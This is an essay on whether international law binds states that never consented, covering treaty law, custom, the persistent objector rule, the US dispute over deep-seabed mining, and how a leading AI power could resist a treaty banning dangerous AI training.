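# Whether international rules can bind states that never consented to them

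## How consent works in international law

International law governs relations between states, on matters such as the treatment of diplomats, the limits of coastal waters and the testing of nuclear weapons. Unlike a national legal system, it has no legislature that can pass a statute over the objections of a minority. States make most of its rules themselves, either through treaties, which are written agreements, or through custom, which is unwritten law based on what states generally do and accept as law. Lawyers therefore often describe consent as the foundation of the system.

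International law generally binds states only to rules they have agreed to. One state's refusal may therefore defeat a restriction on something that endangers everybody. This problem has arisen in arms control and the law of the sea, and it would arise for any worldwide limit on advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

### Treaties

The rules about treaties are themselves in a treaty, the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which opened for signature in 1969 and entered into force in 1980. Under it, a state usually joins a major treaty in stages. Negotiators settle a text, and at a large conference a two-thirds majority is normally enough to adopt it. Adoption binds nobody, including the states that voted in favour. A representative of each willing state then signs. Some treaties bind on signature, but most important ones also require ratification, the formal act by which a state tells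 the others that it consents to be bound. Under Article 18, a state that has signed but not yet ratified must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it makes clear that it does not intend to join. Once the treaty is in force for a state, that state must perform it in good faith and cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for not doing so. Lawyers call the underlying principle *pacta sunt servanda*, "agreements must be kept".

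Consent also determines which of a treaty's terms bind a state. When it joins, a state may often attach a reservation that excludes or changes particular provisions as they apply to it. If the other parties later amend the treaty, a party that rejects the amendment remains bound by the old text.

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty cannot impose duties on a non-party (a state that has not joined it) or give it rights unless that state agrees. A non-party takes on a duty only if the parties intended to create one for it and it expressly accepts that duty in writing, whereas its assent to a right is presumed until it indicates otherwise. Some lawyers claim exceptions for particular kinds of treaty, such as those that settle the status of a territory. Article 38 also leaves open the possibility that a rule that began in a treaty will come to bind non-parties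 as custom.

A state can be bound by a treaty it accepted reluctantly. Craven notes in *The Ends of Consent* that the drafters of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties repeatedly treated free consent as indispensable to treaty law. Yet the Convention protects that freedom narrowly. Article 52 makes a treaty void if it was procured by the threat or use of force in violation of the United Nations (UN) Charter, and "force" is usually read to mean armed force. On that reading, a government that ratifies a treaty because it fears losing its export markets has still consented.

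### Custom

States do not have to sign anything for a rule of customary international law to form. The standard modern account is the *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) by the International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists that restates and develops international law. Under the *Draft conclusions*, a customary rule exists when there is a general practice among states and they accept it as law. This acceptance, called *opinio juris*, is the belief that the practice is legally required or permitted, not merely convenient.

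State practice includes both words and deeds, such as diplomatic protests, statutes, court judgments and naval patrols. A deliberate decision to do nothing sometimes counts too. The states taking part must be numerous and varied enough to represent the interests at stake, and their conduct must be consistent. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, has asked for practice that is "both extensive and virtually uniform". There is no minimum period, although the International Law Commission rejects the idea of "instant custom". A UN General Assembly resolution cannot create a customary rule by itself.

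Opinio juris, the belief that the law requires a practice, distinguishes customary law from habit. States roll out red carpets for visiting heads of state, but no government believes the law requires it to. The need for opinio juris also makes it harder for a treaty to become custom. When parties obey a treaty, the obvious explanation is that they promised to, so their conduct towards one another proves little about what they think the law requires of all states. The Commission therefore looks more closely at how parties deal with non-parties and how non-parties deal with one another.

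The International Law Association's *Statement of Principles Applicable to the Formation of General Customary International Law* (2000), drafted by a committee of scholars and practitioners, treats a sufficiently uniform and representative practice as enough in most cases, without separate proof of belief.

On either view, much of the acceptance behind custom is silent. The Association gives the example of a coastal state that claims the right to keep foreign warships out of its territorial sea. If another state sends a warship through without asking and the coastal state does not protest, its silence can amount to a tacit admission that foreign warships have a right to pass. The Commission allows this kind of inference only if the silent state knew of the practice and had time to respond, and the practice called for a response, typically because it harmed that state's interests. Forteau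 (2015), in *Identification of customary international law*, a statement on behalf of the Commission's drafting committee, mentioned that political pressure might also keep a state from reacting. A state that stays silent because of such pressure has not thereby accepted the practice as law.

### States that never spoke

Once a general customary rule has formed, it binds every state except one that has objected openly and consistently since the rule was forming. Nobody has to show that a particular state agreed. The Association points out that it would be impossible to prove that every state positively consented to the rules on diplomatic immunity or piracy, yet virtually everyone accepts that those rules bind all states. It adds that a rule can form even if most states have not engaged in the practice, as long as those that have are representative and there is no significant dissent.

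Courts have done the same. In *Nottebohm* (1955), the ICJ applied a rule that a country can bring an international claim on a person's behalf only if that person has a genuine link with it. The court examined the general practice of other states and showed no concern with whether Liechtenstein and Guatemala, the parties to the dispute, had ever recognised the rule.

The idea of consent is harder to apply to states that came into being after a rule had formed. The number of states rose from 51 in 1945 to 144 in 1975, largely because the European empires broke up (Bernstorff and Dann, *The Battle for International Law*, 2019). On the orthodox view, each new state was bound by all existing customary law from the day of its independence. The same applies to an old state that takes up a new activity. A country launching its first satellite, for example, is bound by whatever customary space law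 already exists.

The Association cites Poland and India as evidence that new states accept this. Neither argued, when it appeared before the international courts as a young state, that being new freed it from older rules. The states that emerged from the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia disagreed about which of their predecessors' treaties they had inherited, but none denied that custom bound it. This shows that the orthodox view describes the law correctly, but it is weaker evidence of consent, because a new state has strong reasons to rely on rules that protect its borders and diplomats, and little chance of being treated as a state if it rejects the rest. Outside the courtroom, many new states did protest. Bernstorff and Dann describe how governments and lawyers from the former colonies challenged the legitimacy of a legal system that had developed without them and had been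 used to justify their subjugation.

Defenders of consent reply that silence is a form of agreement. Besson (2017), in *Law Beyond the State*, argues that each state tacitly consents to an emerging custom and can withdraw that consent by objecting, and that new states can do so too. The argument has some force for a state that watched a rule develop and could have objected. It is much weaker for new states, because both the Commission and the Association hold that an objection counts only if it comes before the rule has formed, when those states did not yet exist. *Significance of state consent for the legitimate authority of customary international law* raises the further problem that real tacit consent is hard to detect, because from the outside it looks like forced acquiescence or mere habit.

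### The *Lotus* judgment and the voluntarist view

Voluntarism is the view that states are bound only because they have willed it. Its best-known judicial statement comes from a case about a collision at sea. On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer *Lotus* collided on the high seas with a Turkish collier, the *Boz-Kourt*, which sank. Eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkish police arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer who had been on watch, and a Turkish court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine. France protested, and the two governments agreed to take the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the ICJ.

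In the *Lotus* case of 1927, France argued before the Permanent Court of International Justice that Turkey had to point to a rule of international law giving it jurisdiction. Turkey answered that it could prosecute unless a rule forbade it. The judges divided equally, and the President's casting vote decided the case for Turkey. The Court reasoned that the rules binding states "emanate from their own free will", as expressed in treaties or in generally accepted usages, and concluded that "restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed".

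France had also argued that states other than the ship's own rarely prosecuted in collision cases, and that this showed a customary ban. The Court rejected the inference because abstention creates custom only when states abstain out of a sense of duty, and these states might have had no reason to prosecute.

The *Lotus* presumption helps a state that wants to stay outside a restriction, because anyone who objects to its conduct must find a rule against it, and the state does not have to find one permitting it. But the judgment supports voluntarism less fully than its famous sentence suggests. The Court spoke of usages "generally accepted", which is a lower standard than acceptance by the particular state being judged, and the Association notes that the Court did not look for specifically French or Turkish participation in the practice it examined. Judge Loder, dissenting, thought the majority's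 starting point was contrary to the spirit of international law, which in his view rested on a general consensus that states had to respect even where no treaty confirmed it.

A deeper objection is that consent cannot explain its own binding force. If a treaty binds a state because the state agreed to it, something must explain why agreement binds. An earlier agreement to honour agreements would raise the same question. The Vienna Convention cannot provide the explanation either, because it is itself a treaty. The encyclopedia article *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* also counts only 118 parties as of February 2026, compared with the UN's 193 members. The Convention's preamble describes *pacta sunt servanda* as a principle that states already recognise universally. Besson defends state consent but accepts the philosopher Liam Murphy's objection that no state ever consented to the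 principle that makes treaties a source of law.

So at least one rule binds states without their agreement, and voluntarism fails to explain why international law binds at all. This objection leaves open a more modest claim, that treaties and custom, the accepted ways of making law, never impose a duty on a state that has not agreed to it. Murphy thinks this claim is coherent but now false, and cites the duties of new states under custom, the law made by international organisations, and peremptory norms, which permit no exception by treaty or objection. Besson thinks it is still true. Their disagreement matters more to a state refusing a particular restriction than the question of why international law binds at all, and the case of the new states favours Murphy.

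### Bound, rightly bound, and open to enforcement

Arguments about states that refuse a rule often conflate three questions: whether the rule legally binds the state, whether binding the state would be legitimate, and what other states may do to make it comply.

During decolonisation, custom legally bound new states that had good grounds to question its legitimacy because of how it was made. A state can also be legally free of a rule that it has no legitimate reason to reject. *The Limits of Consent in International Law* mentions Myanmar, which had not joined the 1977 Second Protocol to the Geneva Conventions and so was not technically bound by its protections for civilians in civil wars. Hardly anyone would say that Myanmar's refusal to join gave it a moral claim to treat those civilians worse. Custom may require some of the same protections.

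Whether a rule binds a state is a separate question from whether anyone can enforce it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of International Law*, sceptics who doubt that international law is law most often cite the role of consent and the absence of a central enforcement system. A state may have a clear duty even when no court has power to hear a complaint against it; France and Turkey brought the *Lotus* case to The Hague by special agreement. States can also put pressure on a government that has broken no rule. Unless they have promised otherwise, they may stop selling it goods or lending it money simply because they dislike what it is doing.

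### A test case: the AI treaty and the state that refuses

Suppose that 150 states join a treaty that bans training AI systems above a danger threshold. Training is the computing process that produces an AI model, and training the most capable models requires very large data centres. Around forty states do not join. Most of them could not do such training anyway, so their absence changes little. A holdout is a non-party whose refusal matters because it can do what the treaty restricts.

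In one version, the holdout is a small state with one large data centre. It has little influence in world affairs, but a company could go there to run the training that the parties forbid at home. In the other version, the holdout is a leading AI power whose companies build some of the most capable systems. Without that state, the treaty fails to address a large part of the danger, and the parties have far fewer ways to pressure it than they would a small state.

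Article 34 of the Vienna Convention treats the leading AI power and the small state alike. Neither has signed the treaty, so neither has even the limited duty that Article 18 places on signatories. Under the *Lotus* presumption, both may keep training AI models until someone identifies a rule from another source that forbids it. Custom may treat them differently, because a practice is harder to call representative when a leading AI power rejects it than when one small state does. The small state is also more exposed to pressure. If the parties cut off its supply of advanced chips and it ratified to get them back, the treaty would bind it, because Article 52 would not void that consent.

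## States that object to a customary rule from the start

A state is exempt from a general customary rule if it has objected openly and consistently since the rule was forming. Lawyers call such a state a persistent objector, and this is the only recognised exemption.

### What the objector has to do

The International Law Commission set out the persistent objector rule in Conclusion 15 of its 2018 conclusions on custom. If a state objected to a customary rule while that rule was still forming, the rule is "not opposable" to the state for as long as it maintains its objection. Other states cannot rely on the rule against the objector, but they remain bound by it themselves. The objection must be "clearly expressed, made known to other States, and maintained persistently". An objection does not exempt a state from peremptory norms.

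Green, in *The Persistent Objector Rule in the Work of the International Law Commission*, drew on his six-year study of the rule to compare these requirements with how states have used it. An objection needs no particular form, but it has to reach other governments, because they need to know where they stand. A state can object through statements alone. The United Kingdom, for example, objected to the ban on reprisals against civilians in wartime and did not need to carry out any reprisals to maintain its objection. Green found that other states do not treat contrary conduct as an objection unless an explicit statement accompanies it.

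A single protest is not enough. How often a state must repeat its objection depends on the circumstances, but the Commission expects it to object again whenever silence would suggest that it had changed its mind, for example at a conference it attends where other states reaffirm the rule. It need not respond every time if its position is already well known.

An objection must also be consistent to count as persistent, although Conclusion 15 does not use the word "consistent". Green thinks that even after many objections, one explicit statement to the contrary probably defeats the objection, and gives Turkey's position on anti-personnel landmines as an example. The Commission's commentary sets a slightly looser standard of no "significant contradictions". Green accepts that states do not always demand perfect consistency, but notes that they have sometimes refused to overlook even minor lapses.

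The state must keep objecting after the rule has formed. If it stops, it loses its exemption from the rule.

A state that first objects after a customary rule already exists is still bound by it, and is in breach if it refuses to comply. Elias, in *Some Remarks on the Persistent Objector Rule in Customary International Law*, describes a late objector as trying to change the law, which it cannot do alone. Green defends the cut-off because it keeps the law stable and the number of exemptions small. If states could leave a customary rule whenever they liked, nobody could rely on one for long. A few scholars have argued that states should be able to withdraw from custom, much as they withdraw from treaties, but the Commission did not adopt the idea.

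The cut-off is hard to apply because customary rules do not come into being on a known date, so even a watchful government may learn only afterwards that it objected too late. The Commission admits that it may be difficult to tell an early objection from a violation, and observes that a state's position is safer if it objects as soon as it can.

A state that claims the exemption must prove that it qualifies. Egede argues in *2025 Executive Order on Seabed Mining* that the standard of proof should be high. If any government could excuse itself on slight evidence, a customary rule would in effect need unanimous support rather than general practice.

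### Two judgments from the 1950s

Lawyers usually trace the rule to two ICJ judgments. The *Asylum* case (1950) began when Víctor Raúl Haya de la Torre, a Peruvian politician wanted over a failed rebellion, took refuge in the Colombian embassy in Lima. Colombia granted him asylum and claimed that its classification of his alleged offence as political bound Peru, relying on what it called a regional Latin American custom. The ICJ found that Colombia had not proved the custom. It added that even if some Latin American states had such a custom, Colombia could not invoke it against Peru, which had "repudiated it" by not ratifying the treaties that contained the rule.

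The *Anglo-Norwegian Fisheries* case (1951) concerned a belt of coastal water that Norway had reserved for its own fishermen. Norway measured the belt from straight lines drawn between the outermost points of its jagged coast. The United Kingdom, whose trawlers fished there, argued that customary law allowed a state to draw such a line across a bay only if the line was no more than ten miles long. The ICJ replied that the ten-mile limit had not become a general rule. It added that the limit would in any event appear not to apply to Norway, which had always opposed attempts to apply it to the Norwegian coast.

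In both cases the ICJ had already found that there was no customary rule, so its remarks about states that object to one were *obiter*, meaning they were not needed to decide the case. Antonio Cassese, whom Egede quotes, thought that the only explicit support for the doctrine was these two remarks and the arguments that Norway and the United Kingdom put to the court in 1951. *Incoherent and Ineffective* (Dumberry 2010) cites the American scholar Ted Stein's observation that those arguments relied on a few academic writers and gave no example of state practice. *Asylum* is also a doubtful precedent for worldwide rules, because it dealt with a regional custom. The British jurist Ian Brownlie read *Fisheries* as a case in which Norway objected late and other states acquiesced.

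These are fair criticisms, and the two judgments would not establish the rule by themselves. But the objection that the remarks were obiter matters less than it would in an English or American court. As Elias and another supporter of the rule, Maurice Mendelson, have pointed out, international law has no doctrine of binding precedent, so even the central reasoning of an ICJ judgment is only persuasive in later cases. Other courts have since endorsed the rule, including Germany's Federal Constitutional Court in 1977 and a United States court of appeals in 1992. The United Kingdom's acceptance of the principle in *Fisheries* is also some support for the rule, since the principle helped its opponent.

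### Whether the rule exists and whether it helps

The American scholar Anthony D'Amato wrote in 2014 that no state had ever invoked the rule in practice. Green calls this "patently, demonstrably wrong". In 2005, for instance, when Vietnamese plaintiffs sued the manufacturers of Agent Orange, the United States government told the court that its consistent public statements exempted it from any customary ban on chemical herbicides in war. Green also rejects Mendelson's claim that there is a wealth of such practice. He thinks states have used the rule more often this century, but still not very often.

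A substantial minority of the Commission's members doubted that the rule existed or thought the evidence for it too slight. Conclusion 15 is headed "Persistent objector" because some of them would not call it a rule. Governments seem to have had fewer doubts. In the submissions he reviewed, Green found no state that objected to including it, and Switzerland endorsed the rule but said it had never used it. Since states make customary law, their acceptance of the rule is better evidence of whether it exists than how rarely they have needed it.

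Cassese objected more broadly that international relations had become too community-minded to let one state opt out of a general rule. South Africa is the best example for his view. It resisted the prohibition of apartheid for decades, and no one accepted that this exempted it. But Dumberry, also a critic of the persistent objector rule, concedes that the example has limited value because the ban on apartheid is a peremptory norm. It does not show whether a state can exempt itself from an ordinary rule, such as one about fishing limits or mineral rights.

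Jonathan Charney, whose 1985 article is still the best-known attack on the rule, thought it made no sense in theory. If custom rests on consent, a state that dissents is free whether it objects once or repeatedly, so no special rule about persistence is needed. If custom does not rest on consent, the objections are irrelevant. Elias answers that consent need not be all or nothing. A general rule can form without the agreement of every state, and the law can still exempt a state that refused early and clearly. Green concedes that consent cannot explain why a state must keep repeating its objection, but he defends the requirement on practical grounds, because repetition shows that the objector is serious and lets other states know its position. On this account the rule is a compromise between consent and majority rule, and it can exist despite being untidy, as many legal rules do.

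Charney's other, more damaging criticism is that nobody had cited a case in which an objector "effectively maintained its status after the rule became well accepted". One of his examples is Japan, which from the 1960s resisted other Pacific states' claims to exclusive fishing zones twelve miles wide but eventually accepted both those zones and the much larger economic zones that followed. Several writers who support the persistent objector rule admit that objectors tend to give in.

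Elias replies that Japan was not bound while it was objecting. The coastal states had to negotiate with it, and the resulting agreements were deliberately vague about whether those states' claims were lawful. Japan became bound when it stopped objecting, as one would expect under the rule. The Soviet-era jurist Gennady Danilenko argued more generally that a state may have a legal right to stay outside a customary rule but be unable to keep exercising that right. Green considers the need to keep objecting useful because it tends to bring exempt states back under the general law.

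Some states have also maintained their objections. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho (2025), in *May the United States Unilaterally Conduct or Regulate Activities in the Area*, mentions Turkey's rejection of the twelve-mile limit for territorial seas, Iran's objection to the right of transit through straits, and Colombia's stance on the legal status of islands. Charney's charge is therefore too sweeping, and it does not show that the persistent objector rule is absent from the law. It does suggest that an exemption usually lasts only as long as a government is willing to accept the damage to its relations with other states.

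### The United States and the deep seabed

The most important current dispute over persistent objection concerns minerals on the floor of the Pacific. The Clarion-Clipperton Zone, which lies between Hawaii and Mexico and beyond any state's jurisdiction, holds vast quantities of polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps rich in metals such as nickel, cobalt and manganese. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea calls the seabed beyond national jurisdiction "the Area" and declares it and its resources the common heritage of mankind. Under Part XI of the Convention, no state may claim or exercise rights over the minerals except through the system that the International Seabed Authority administers. The Convention has 170 parties, but the United States is not one of them.

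The United States is not a party to the Convention, so the common heritage principle binds it only if the principle has become custom. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho argues that it has, citing the Convention's near-universal membership and the protests against earlier attempts to mine outside it. He also argues that the principle would be largely useless if outsiders could mine on their own. The United States maintains that seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas, like fishing. James Kraska, an American professor of the law of the sea, defended that position in a 2025 article. According to Egede, Kraska also argues that even if the principle is custom, the United States is exempt as a persistent objector, based on executive statements, diplomatic conduct and, above all, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980.

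Under the 1980 Act, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) can license American companies to explore and mine the international seabed. Congress described such mining as a freedom of the high seas. But in the same section it affirmed US support for a 1970 UN General Assembly resolution that declared the minerals of the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind. It also said it expected a future treaty to define "common heritage". Congress intended the Act to apply only until an acceptable international regime was in place.

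The Reagan administration then rejected Part XI. In 1984 NOAA issued four exploration licences, and the United States agreed with Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom to coordinate their mining plans outside the Convention. The Group of 77, which represents developing countries, called the arrangement "wholly illegal". At this stage the American claim to an exemption was respectable. Elias, writing before 1994, cites Brownlie's suggestion that the dissenting states might count as persistent objectors. He also quotes Robin Churchill and Vaughan Lowe, two British authorities on the law of the sea. They thought the ICJ would probably find the national mining laws inconsistent with the UN's declarations on the seabed, but would probably also find that the declarations did not legally prevent those states from enacting such laws.

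The American record after that is harder to defend. In 1994 governments negotiated an agreement that rewrote much of Part XI to meet Western complaints but reaffirmed in its preamble that the Area is the common heritage of mankind. The United States signed it. It also applied the agreement provisionally and was a provisional member of the Seabed Authority until November 1998, although it could have declined, as Morocco did. Presidents Clinton, George W. Bush and Obama all supported joining the Convention, but the Senate never consented. In 2016, during negotiations on marine biodiversity, the American delegation said it supported applying the common heritage concept to minerals in the Area, "as is clearly articulated in the Law of the Sea Convention". In 2023 the United States signed the resulting treaty, which includes common heritage among its guiding principles.

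US policy changed in April 2025, when President Trump issued an executive order instructing the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NOAA, to speed up licences and mining permits under the 1980 Act for areas beyond national jurisdiction. China, the European Union and the Seabed Authority's Secretary-General objected. In June 2025 the United States told a meeting of the Convention's parties that the Convention's rules on seabed mining did not bind it, and that its practice and statements had been "clear and consistent on this matter for over 40 years". In July it made nearly the same statement to the Seabed Authority's assembly, adding that its support for certain General Assembly resolutions did not amount to acquiescence in the common heritage concept.

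Egede replies that the United States has been an inconsistent objector. He argues that in the 1980s it opposed the way Part XI implemented the common heritage principle but did not oppose the principle itself. It then signed an agreement that kept the principle and took a provisional seat in the body that applies it. He also finds no evidence that the Senate withheld consent because of the principle. Egede is not a detached observer, since he sits on the Seabed Authority's Legal and Technical Commission, though he writes in a personal capacity. However, the documents he relies on are public, and most come from the American government.

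One reading of the record favours Kraska. On this reading, the United States always supported common heritage as a broad aspiration but always denied that it made mining unlawful for a state outside the treaty. The 1980 Act fits this reading well, because Congress treated the principle as still undefined. American support for the 1970 resolution fits it too, since the American representative said at the time that a future regime would work out the meaning of "common heritage".

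The American delegation's 2016 statement is inconsistent with a claim of forty years of steady objection. The Convention had defined the principle by then, and the delegation endorsed it as the Convention articulates it, including the ban on mining outside the system. The United States' provisional membership of the Seabed Authority is also hard to reconcile with that claim. A state that claims to have objected steadily bears the burden of proof, so doubts count against it.

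In the *Domingues* case in 2002, the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights rejected a similar claim that the United States had persistently objected to a ban on executing people for crimes they committed as children. The Commission observed that the United States had itself set a minimum age of eighteen for the federal death penalty. The 1980 Act creates the same kind of difficulty, because it is central to the claim of persistent objection but also endorses the principle being objected to.

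The American claim to be a persistent objector is weak, though it was probably stronger in 1990. The United States may still win a more basic argument, that the common heritage principle never became custom in a form that forbids mining by non-parties. Egede and Cavalcanti de Mello Filho both think the principle is peremptory, which would mean that no state could exempt itself by objecting, but Egede leaves that contested argument aside. No international court has decided any of these points. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, suggests that the Seabed Authority's council could ask for an advisory opinion, and argues that customary duties to prevent pollution bind the United States whether or not it has a right to mine.

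The history also offers Charney some support. All seven states that joined the United States in the 1984 arrangement have since become parties to the Convention.

### Licences and lawsuits in late 2026

No company has mined the international seabed commercially. The four licences of 1984 never led to work at sea under American authority, and the holders of two gave them up in the 1990s. The present dispute centres on The Metals Company, a Canadian firm whose American subsidiary applied to NOAA in 2025 for rights in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. NOAA has certified its exploration application, a step that precedes the licence. According to a Reuters report of 9 November, carried in Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026), the company expected a decision by mid-December on both an exploration licence and a commercial recovery permit.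 The decision was still pending in early December.

Other firms have followed. A Mongabay analysis published in The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (2026) found that companies had sought or obtained American rights over a large part of the Zone, equal to about half the area that the Seabed Authority had already designated for mining activities. Some of the claims overlap with areas under contract to the Authority's licensees or areas reserved for developing countries. The Authority has not approved any commercial mining either, and its council postponed the rules for it again in July 2026, as Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal* reported.

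The United States is also opening the seabed in its own waters, where the common heritage principle does not apply and no other state's consent is needed. Tomassoni (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* on 20 November that a private company had bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres of federal waters. Only the international applications raise the question of whether the United States is bound by a rule it rejects, though news reports often treat them and these leases as one policy.

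The lawsuits so far concern American statutes, not whether the United States is a persistent objector. In a case filed on 30 September, the Center for Biological Diversity and a Hawaiian conservation group allege that NOAA broke the 1980 Act by certifying The Metals Company's application without letting the public see the relevant documents (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). On 30 November, a federal court halted Trump administration plans for mining in the Pacific under the Endangered Species Act because regulators had not assessed the risks to endangered marine life (Common Dreams, *After First Deep-Sea Mining Auction, Court Affirms 'Reckless' Trump Plan Violates US Law*, 2026).

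If NOAA issues a recovery permit, the United States will have rejected the common heritage principle much more clearly than it did with the dormant licences of 1984. But if the principle became custom before 2025, the United States needed to have objected consistently before then, and a new permit cannot supply that earlier objection.

### What a leading AI power would have to say

In the test case, the persistent objector rule would matter to a leading AI power only if the treaty's ban on dangerous training also became custom despite that power's opposition. The power would have to start objecting long before then, because customary rules can grow out of UN resolutions and conference declarations years before anyone can say with confidence that they exist. A cautious government would therefore object to the first resolution or draft text that treated such training as unlawful for every state,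 without waiting to see how many states ratify the treaty.

The state would also need to object to the ban itself. If it complained only about the treaty's inspections, or said that the threshold was too low, other states could answer that it accepted the ban and disliked only how the treaty implemented it. Egede says the same about American opposition to Part XI. It would be safer for the government to say that it does not accept that international law forbids this training, and will not regard itself as bound by any customary rule that does. Refusing to ratify might help, since the ICJ counted such a refusal against Colombia's claim in *Asylum*. But a state can stay out of a treaty and still accept most of its contents as custom, so refusing alone leaves its view of the law unclear.

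The AI power could object without training anything. It would not be exempt if its government never stated a legal position, even if its companies completed a dozen training runs above the threshold. Secret runs would not count as objections, because other states would not know about them.

A country whose successive governments disagree would find it hard to object consistently. Suppose one administration objects for six years. The next signs the treaty, applies it provisionally and asks the legislature to approve it. The legislature refuses, and a third administration resumes the objection. The country's claim to be exempt would then look much like the American claim over the seabed. Voting for a resolution that called the training unlawful, or joining a summit declaration that did, could weaken the claim similarly. A domestic law against such training would weaken it less, because a state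 may restrict its own companies without believing that international law requires it to. The government would be wise to say, when the law is passed, that international law does not require it.

The exemption never becomes permanent. For as long as the AI power wanted to stay free of the ban, it would have to repeat its objection whenever silence might look like acceptance, for example at a review conference ten or twenty years later. Making these statements would be easy, but the pressure that came with them might do the objector considerable harm, since a valid objection would not oblige the parties to keep selling it chips or to admit its companies to their markets.

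A small state with one large data centre would have to meet the same requirements, and its objection would carry the same legal weight. But while the ban was becoming custom, the state might have had no data centre and so no reason to take a position. If it first objected after a foreign company later offered to build one, it would be too late. A leading AI power is much more likely to notice an emerging rule against its own industry while there is still time to object.

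## Specially affected states and custom on frontier AI

A leading AI power may be able to stop a customary rule from forming by rejecting it. A practice becomes custom only if it includes the practice of specially affected states, meaning those whose interests or activities the proposed rule would affect most. Blocking a rule in this way would go further than persistent objection, which exempts only the objector from a rule that binds all other states.

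### The North Sea cases

The doctrine comes from a dispute over the seabed of the North Sea. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to fix their boundaries with West Germany by equidistance, with each point on the line equally far from the nearest points of the two coasts. Because Germany's coast curves inwards, this method would have left it with a small share. The 1958 Geneva Convention on the Continental Shelf prescribed equidistance where neighbours could not agree and no special circumstances justified another line. West Germany had never ratified the Convention, but Denmark and the Netherlands argued that the rule bound it anyway, as custom.

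The International Court of Justice (1969) rejected the argument. It first asked whether the equidistance rule had a "norm-creating character", meaning that it could serve as a general rule of law. The Court doubted this because the Convention required states to seek agreement before using equidistance, the meaning of "special circumstances" was unclear, and parties could opt out of the provision by reservation.

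The Court then considered how many states had joined the treaty and which ones they were. It accepted that very wide and representative participation in a treaty might turn one of its rules into custom, even within a few years, "provided it included that of States whose interests were specially affected". Even allowing for landlocked countries, which had no reason to join, it found the number of ratifications too small. It also refused to assume that the absent states supported the rule. Some might have stayed out for reasons other than disapproval, but the Court considered those reasons speculative.

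The Court also said that practice over a short period could create custom if it was extensive and virtually uniform, included the specially affected states, and showed a general recognition that the law required it. Denmark and the Netherlands cited about fifteen boundaries drawn by equidistance. More than half of the states concerned were parties to the Convention or soon became parties, so they were presumably applying it. The Court found "not a shred of evidence" that the other states believed custom obliged them to use the method.

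The judges did not explain at length why some states' practice should weigh more. The International Law Commission later reasoned that nobody could sensibly identify a rule about navigation in coastal waters without looking at what coastal states and the states that register ships do. A state's behavior reveals little if it never had a chance to apply the rule, and the Commission also expects the participating states to include those that did.

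### Blocking a rule and escaping one

Any state can become a persistent objector, but according to the International Law Association, only a state or group of states that is important in the activity concerned can prevent a rule from emerging. When that happens, the practice is not representative enough to create a rule, so other states are not bound either.

When specially affected states oppose a rule, whoever relies on the rule has to prove that it exists despite their opposition. This differs from persistent objection, where the objector bears the burden of proof.

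Both doctrines came up in a dispute over one of the 161 customary rules of war that the International Committee of the Red Cross listed in a 2005 study. Rule 45 forbids methods of warfare that cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had consistently denied that any such rule covered nuclear weapons. Henckaerts (2007), who co-wrote the study, replied to American criticism in *Customary International Humanitarian Law*. He conceded that because of these denials the rule had never become custom for nuclear weapons, but maintained that it had for conventional weapons. He wrote that the United States might be exempt from the rule on conventional weapons as a persistent objector, but would have to make that case.

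It is less clear how many specially affected states it takes to block a rule. *The Specially-Affecting States Doctrine*, a 2018 article in the American Journal of International Law, cites a commentator who thought that several could do it but that one alone would not necessarily have a veto. Britain once prevented a rule that neutral convoys were immune from search, although nearly all the continental powers accepted it. But Britain relied on having the strongest navy and being ready to use it, which does not show that it had a legal right to block the rule. South Africa was the state most affected by a ban on apartheid, yet the ban formed without its acquiescence, as Samoa's representative reminded the ICJ in 1995.

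The seabed dispute shows why the number of opposing states matters. Several writers argued that the common heritage principle had not become custom because the few states able to mine the deep seabed opposed it. That argument was strong in 1984, but all the countries then coordinating their mining plans outside the Law of the Sea Convention have since joined it, except the United States. The argument now holds only if the United States alone can prevent the principle from becoming custom.

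### Who qualifies

The United States has used the doctrine more than any other government. It complained that the Red Cross study paid too little attention to specially affected states. The study counted a country as specially affected by a rule if it had taken part in an armed conflict and its conduct there was relevant to that rule. John Bellinger, then the State Department's legal adviser, and William Haynes, then the Pentagon's general counsel, replied in *A US government response to the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2007) that only states with a "distinctive history of participation" in war deserved the label. They also thought the study relied too much on military manuals and UN resolutions and too little on what armies do in the field. Together, these points would give the most weight to the countries that fight most often.

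Henckaerts accepted that such countries produce more practice, and more detailed practice, but did not think this made their practice count for more. The ICJ had been dealing with the law of the sea, where only some states have a coast. He argued that any state can find itself at war, so all states have a legitimate interest in the rules of war.

In *Specially-Affected States and the Formation of Custom*, Heller (2018) found that neither the ICJ nor scholars had worked out the doctrine systematically. Against the American argument, he contended that a coherent version would give the countries of the Global South considerable power over custom. Heller says a state can be specially affected by what it does or by what happens to it. Turkey, for example, is specially affected by refugee law because it processes so many refugees, and by the law of war because other countries' wars drive those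 refugees across its border. He also treats specially affected states as equals, so a new rule needs the support of a majority of them and no single state, however powerful, has a veto.

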